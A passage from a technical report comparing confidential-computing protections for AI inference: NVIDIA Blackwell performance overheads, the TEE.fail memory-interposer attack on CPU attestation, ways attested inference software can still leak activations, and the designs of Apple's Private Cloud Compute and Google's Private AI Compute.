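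Results for Blackwell vary much more. Asad and Grunseid, Yin and Wang (2026), Tinfoil (2026) and NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* all reported measurements between May and July 2026:

| Source | GPU | Slowdown in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | 1–3% less throughput after tuning, 34–39% with an unmodified engine |
| NVIDIA | B300 | 1.0–7.5% less throughput |
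| Yin and Wang | B300 and RTX Pro 6000 | 13–27% less throughput |
| Tinfoil | Blackwell | About 1–30% longer between tokens, and over 100% with few simultaneous requests |

All four sources come from companies with a commercial interest in confidential computing. Their results may differ mainly because of the software they used, since the GPU's arithmetic is almost as fast as usual.

Much of the delay comes from sending instructions to the GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that starting one kernel took 3.45 microseconds in normal mode and 15.7 in confidential mode. vLLM sent about 185 instructions for each decoding step when running Qwen3.5-9B. At an extra 12.25 microseconds each, these add about 2.3 milliseconds per step, which matches the measured increase from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds.

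An engine can avoid most of this delay by recording a sequence of kernels once and then starting the whole sequence with one instruction. In a test program, this reduced the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

The engine also has to copy each new token back to the host. In normal mode, SGLang does this while the GPU works on the next step. In confidential mode, the copy makes the engine wait, and the throughput of Qwen3-8B with 64 simultaneous requests fell from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second. Moving the copy to a separate worker removes the wait. With that change and a few others, Qwen2.5-72B on one GPU lost at most 0.6% in one set of tests, and typically 1.2% in another that varied the lengths of prompts and replies.

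When a model runs on several Blackwell GPUs, they also have to encrypt the traffic between them. MiniMax-M2.7, a 229-billion-parameter model, lost about 1.5% of its throughput on four GPUs and 3% on eight. On eight GPUs, the loss reached 14.4% when replies were only 256 tokens long. Processing the prompt creates most of the traffic between GPUs, and it takes up a larger share of the total time when the reply is short.

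Moving a KV cache off the GPU is slow in confidential mode. The encrypted link carries about 10 GB per second for each GPU, because a single CPU core does the encryption. The 1.2 GB cache of an 8,192-token prompt in Qwen3-8B would take about 0.12 seconds to cross it. Yin and Wang found that restoring a cache can take more than twice as long as in normal mode. Asad and Grunseid recommend keeping caches on the GPU. Luo and colleagues describe instead storing them unencrypted outside the protected memory, which leaves that copy unprotected.

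### TEE.fail and the limits of hardware protection

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, a physical attack on the CPU half of this design. It exploits the way Intel and AMD processors encrypt main memory. If a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the encrypted result is the same both times.

Suppose an attacker watches one address and records the encrypted values 8F, 8F, 2C and 8F. They can't decrypt them, but they know the third value differed from the others. If a program writes different values depending on the bits of a secret key, enough such observations can reveal the key.

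The researchers placed an interposer, a small circuit board that lets an observer record signals, between a DDR5 memory module and its slot. Their equipment cost less than $1,000. They also needed administrator control of the host's operating system. An API client or another tenant would normally have neither physical access to the machine nor administrator control, but data centre staff might have both.

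With this setup, the researchers extracted the keys that an Intel machine uses to sign attestation reports, so they could sign a false report about an unprotected virtual machine. They showed that this also undermines NVIDIA's GPU protection, because a customer relies on the CPU's report to confirm that the software controlling the GPU runs in a confidential virtual machine. A dishonest operator could run the model in an ordinary machine, pass the customer's checks and read every prompt and activation. The researchers didn't need to probe the GPU's memory.

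Two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, became public at about the same time. Both used interposers on older DDR4 memory, and the Battering RAM interposer cost about $50. All three attacks were laboratory demonstrations.

NVIDIA's stated goals include preventing interposers on PCIe links and DDR memory from leaking data or code. TEE.fail used an interposer on DDR memory, and Intel and AMD responded that their products aren't designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. NVIDIA's design depends on Intel and AMD processors, so customers shouldn't expect it to stop these attacks either. They have to rely on the data centre's operator to control who can open the machines.

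### Why attestation can't make leaky software safe

Suppose a hospital uses a model from an AI company, which rents confidential GPUs from a cloud company. The hospital checks the attestation reports, and they are genuine. It now has good evidence that the cloud company can't easily read the model's memory and that the virtual machine started with a particular set of software. But that software could still leak the hospital's data in several ways:

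- **It writes activations to disk.** If the AI company has turned on vLLM's hidden-state extraction, the engine saves the files on a virtual disk that the cloud company controls. Unless the virtual machine encrypts the disk with its own key, the cloud company can read the same activations there that it couldn't read in memory.
- **It returns activations.** Memory encryption doesn't stop an engine from putting hidden states in its replies or answering calls to an open debug endpoint.
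- **It confuses requests.** Like a MIG partition, the virtual machine contains the engine's whole cache pool, so it can't stop a wrong block-table entry from exposing another patient's data.

The hospital's check would pass in all three cases. A hash can show that the software hasn't changed, but someone has to examine the software to find out what it does.

A hash can also match without covering important settings. An operator could run the approved software but change a launch option or environment variable that isn't measured. According to NVIDIA, attestation typically happens once, at startup, so a setting changed later may not appear in the report. To prevent this, the AI company has to include the settings in the measured software and block changes to them while the server runs.

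Staff of the AI company could also read the data if they had accounts on the virtual machine, because anyone who can log in is already inside the area that confidential computing protects from the host. NVIDIA's design therefore protects the AI company from the cloud company more directly than it protects users from the AI company.

### Apple's rules for its servers

Apple designed Private Cloud Compute to protect users from Apple's own staff. In June 2024, its security team described the design in *Private Cloud Compute*. The servers use Apple's chips and a stripped-down operating system based on iOS and macOS.

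A Private Cloud Compute server may use a person's data only to answer their request and must delete it after sending the reply, so it couldn't keep a user's KV cache for a later request. Apple also limits the damage if some data remains by mistake. The server generates a new random encryption key for its data disk at every restart and doesn't save the old one, so nobody can read earlier files after a restart. It also regularly replaces the memory space of the process that runs the model, so leftover data there shouldn't last long.

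Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers have no interactive debugging tools and no remote shell, which would let staff log in and run commands. The servers run only code that Apple has approved and signed, so an employee can't add such tools to a running machine. To copy a hidden state, an engineer would have to put the code for it into a new version of the software.

The servers have no general-purpose logging either. Only predefined log fields and measurements that Apple has reviewed can leave a server. Apple could approve a field for the number of tokens in a request, for example, but a dump of the request's activations would have no field to go in. This protection depends on which fields Apple approves. If it approved a field for free-text error messages, a bug could put part of a prompt into it.

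Outsiders can check whether the software follows these rules. Apple records every production version in a public log that it can't alter without detection, and promises to publish the software itself within 90 days. Before sending a request, the user's device checks the servers' attestations and encrypts the request so that only servers running a version in the log can read it. Apple could still release a version that leaks data, but it couldn't keep that version secret for long.

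In October 2024, Apple released tools that let researchers run the server software on a Mac, along with the source code of some important parts, including the one that filters the logs that leave a server. Apple also offers up to $1 million for the most serious flaws and $50,000 for accidental data disclosures caused by configuration mistakes. But most of the code is available only in compiled form, which is harder to examine. A Mac also can't reproduce some aspects of Apple's servers, such as how they behave with many simultaneous users.

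TEE.fail didn't test Apple's hardware. On Apple's chips, the main memory is in the same package as the processor, so there is no memory slot for an interposer. Apple also photographs server components during manufacturing, seals the machines and checks them again at the data centre. A company outside Apple runs a relay that hides users' IP addresses, which makes it harder to route a particular person's requests to a compromised server. These measures would make a physical attack harder, but users still have to trust Apple's account of how it handles the machines.

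### Apple's plans and Google's alternative

Apple said in October 2025 that it had begun shipping servers for Private Cloud Compute from a new factory in Houston. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models would be based on Google's Gemini and that Apple Intelligence would continue to run on Apple's devices and Private Cloud Compute. Changing the model doesn't in itself change the service's rules for deletion, logging or access.

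Bloomberg reported the same month that the companies were also discussing whether to run a future Siri chatbot on Google's servers. Apple's protections would cover requests to the chatbot only if Google's servers enforced the same rules and Apple's devices could check that they did.

Google introduced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. Its first uses included suggestions and recording summaries on Pixel phones. It runs Gemini on TPUs, Google's AI chips, and uses AMD's memory encryption for the parts that run on CPUs. The servers attest to each other before exchanging data. Google says it discards inputs and results when a session ends and that nobody can open a shell on the TPU machines. As with Apple's service, a relay run by another company hides users' network addresses.

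Google hired the security company NCC Group to review the design of Private AI Compute. The reviewers found a timing leak in the relay that might identify users under some conditions, and three problems in the attestation code that could let an attacker disrupt the service. They concluded that Google had strongly limited the risk of exposing users' data, unless Google as an organisation decided to expose it. At launch, Google gave outside researchers much less software to inspect than Apple did, so users had to rely more on Google and its chosen reviewers.

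The next table compares how the three designs affect the main ways activations can leak, assuming the companies behind the two services follow their published rules.

| Channel | NVIDIA's confidential computing | Private Cloud Compute | Private AI Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debug interfaces | Narrowed: the host loses its hardware tools, but the engine's endpoints can stay open | Closed to staff in production | Narrowed: no shell on the TPU machines |
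| Logs and stored copies | Open, unless the virtual machine encrypts its disks and controls its logs | Narrowed to reviewed log fields and temporary files | Narrowed by deletion after each session |
| Memory shared with other programs | Closed between virtual machines | Closed to outside tenants, who can't run code there | Narrowed by separate virtual machines and memory encryption |
| Memory shared by requests in one engine | Open | Narrowed by deletion and outside inspection | Narrowed by deletion |
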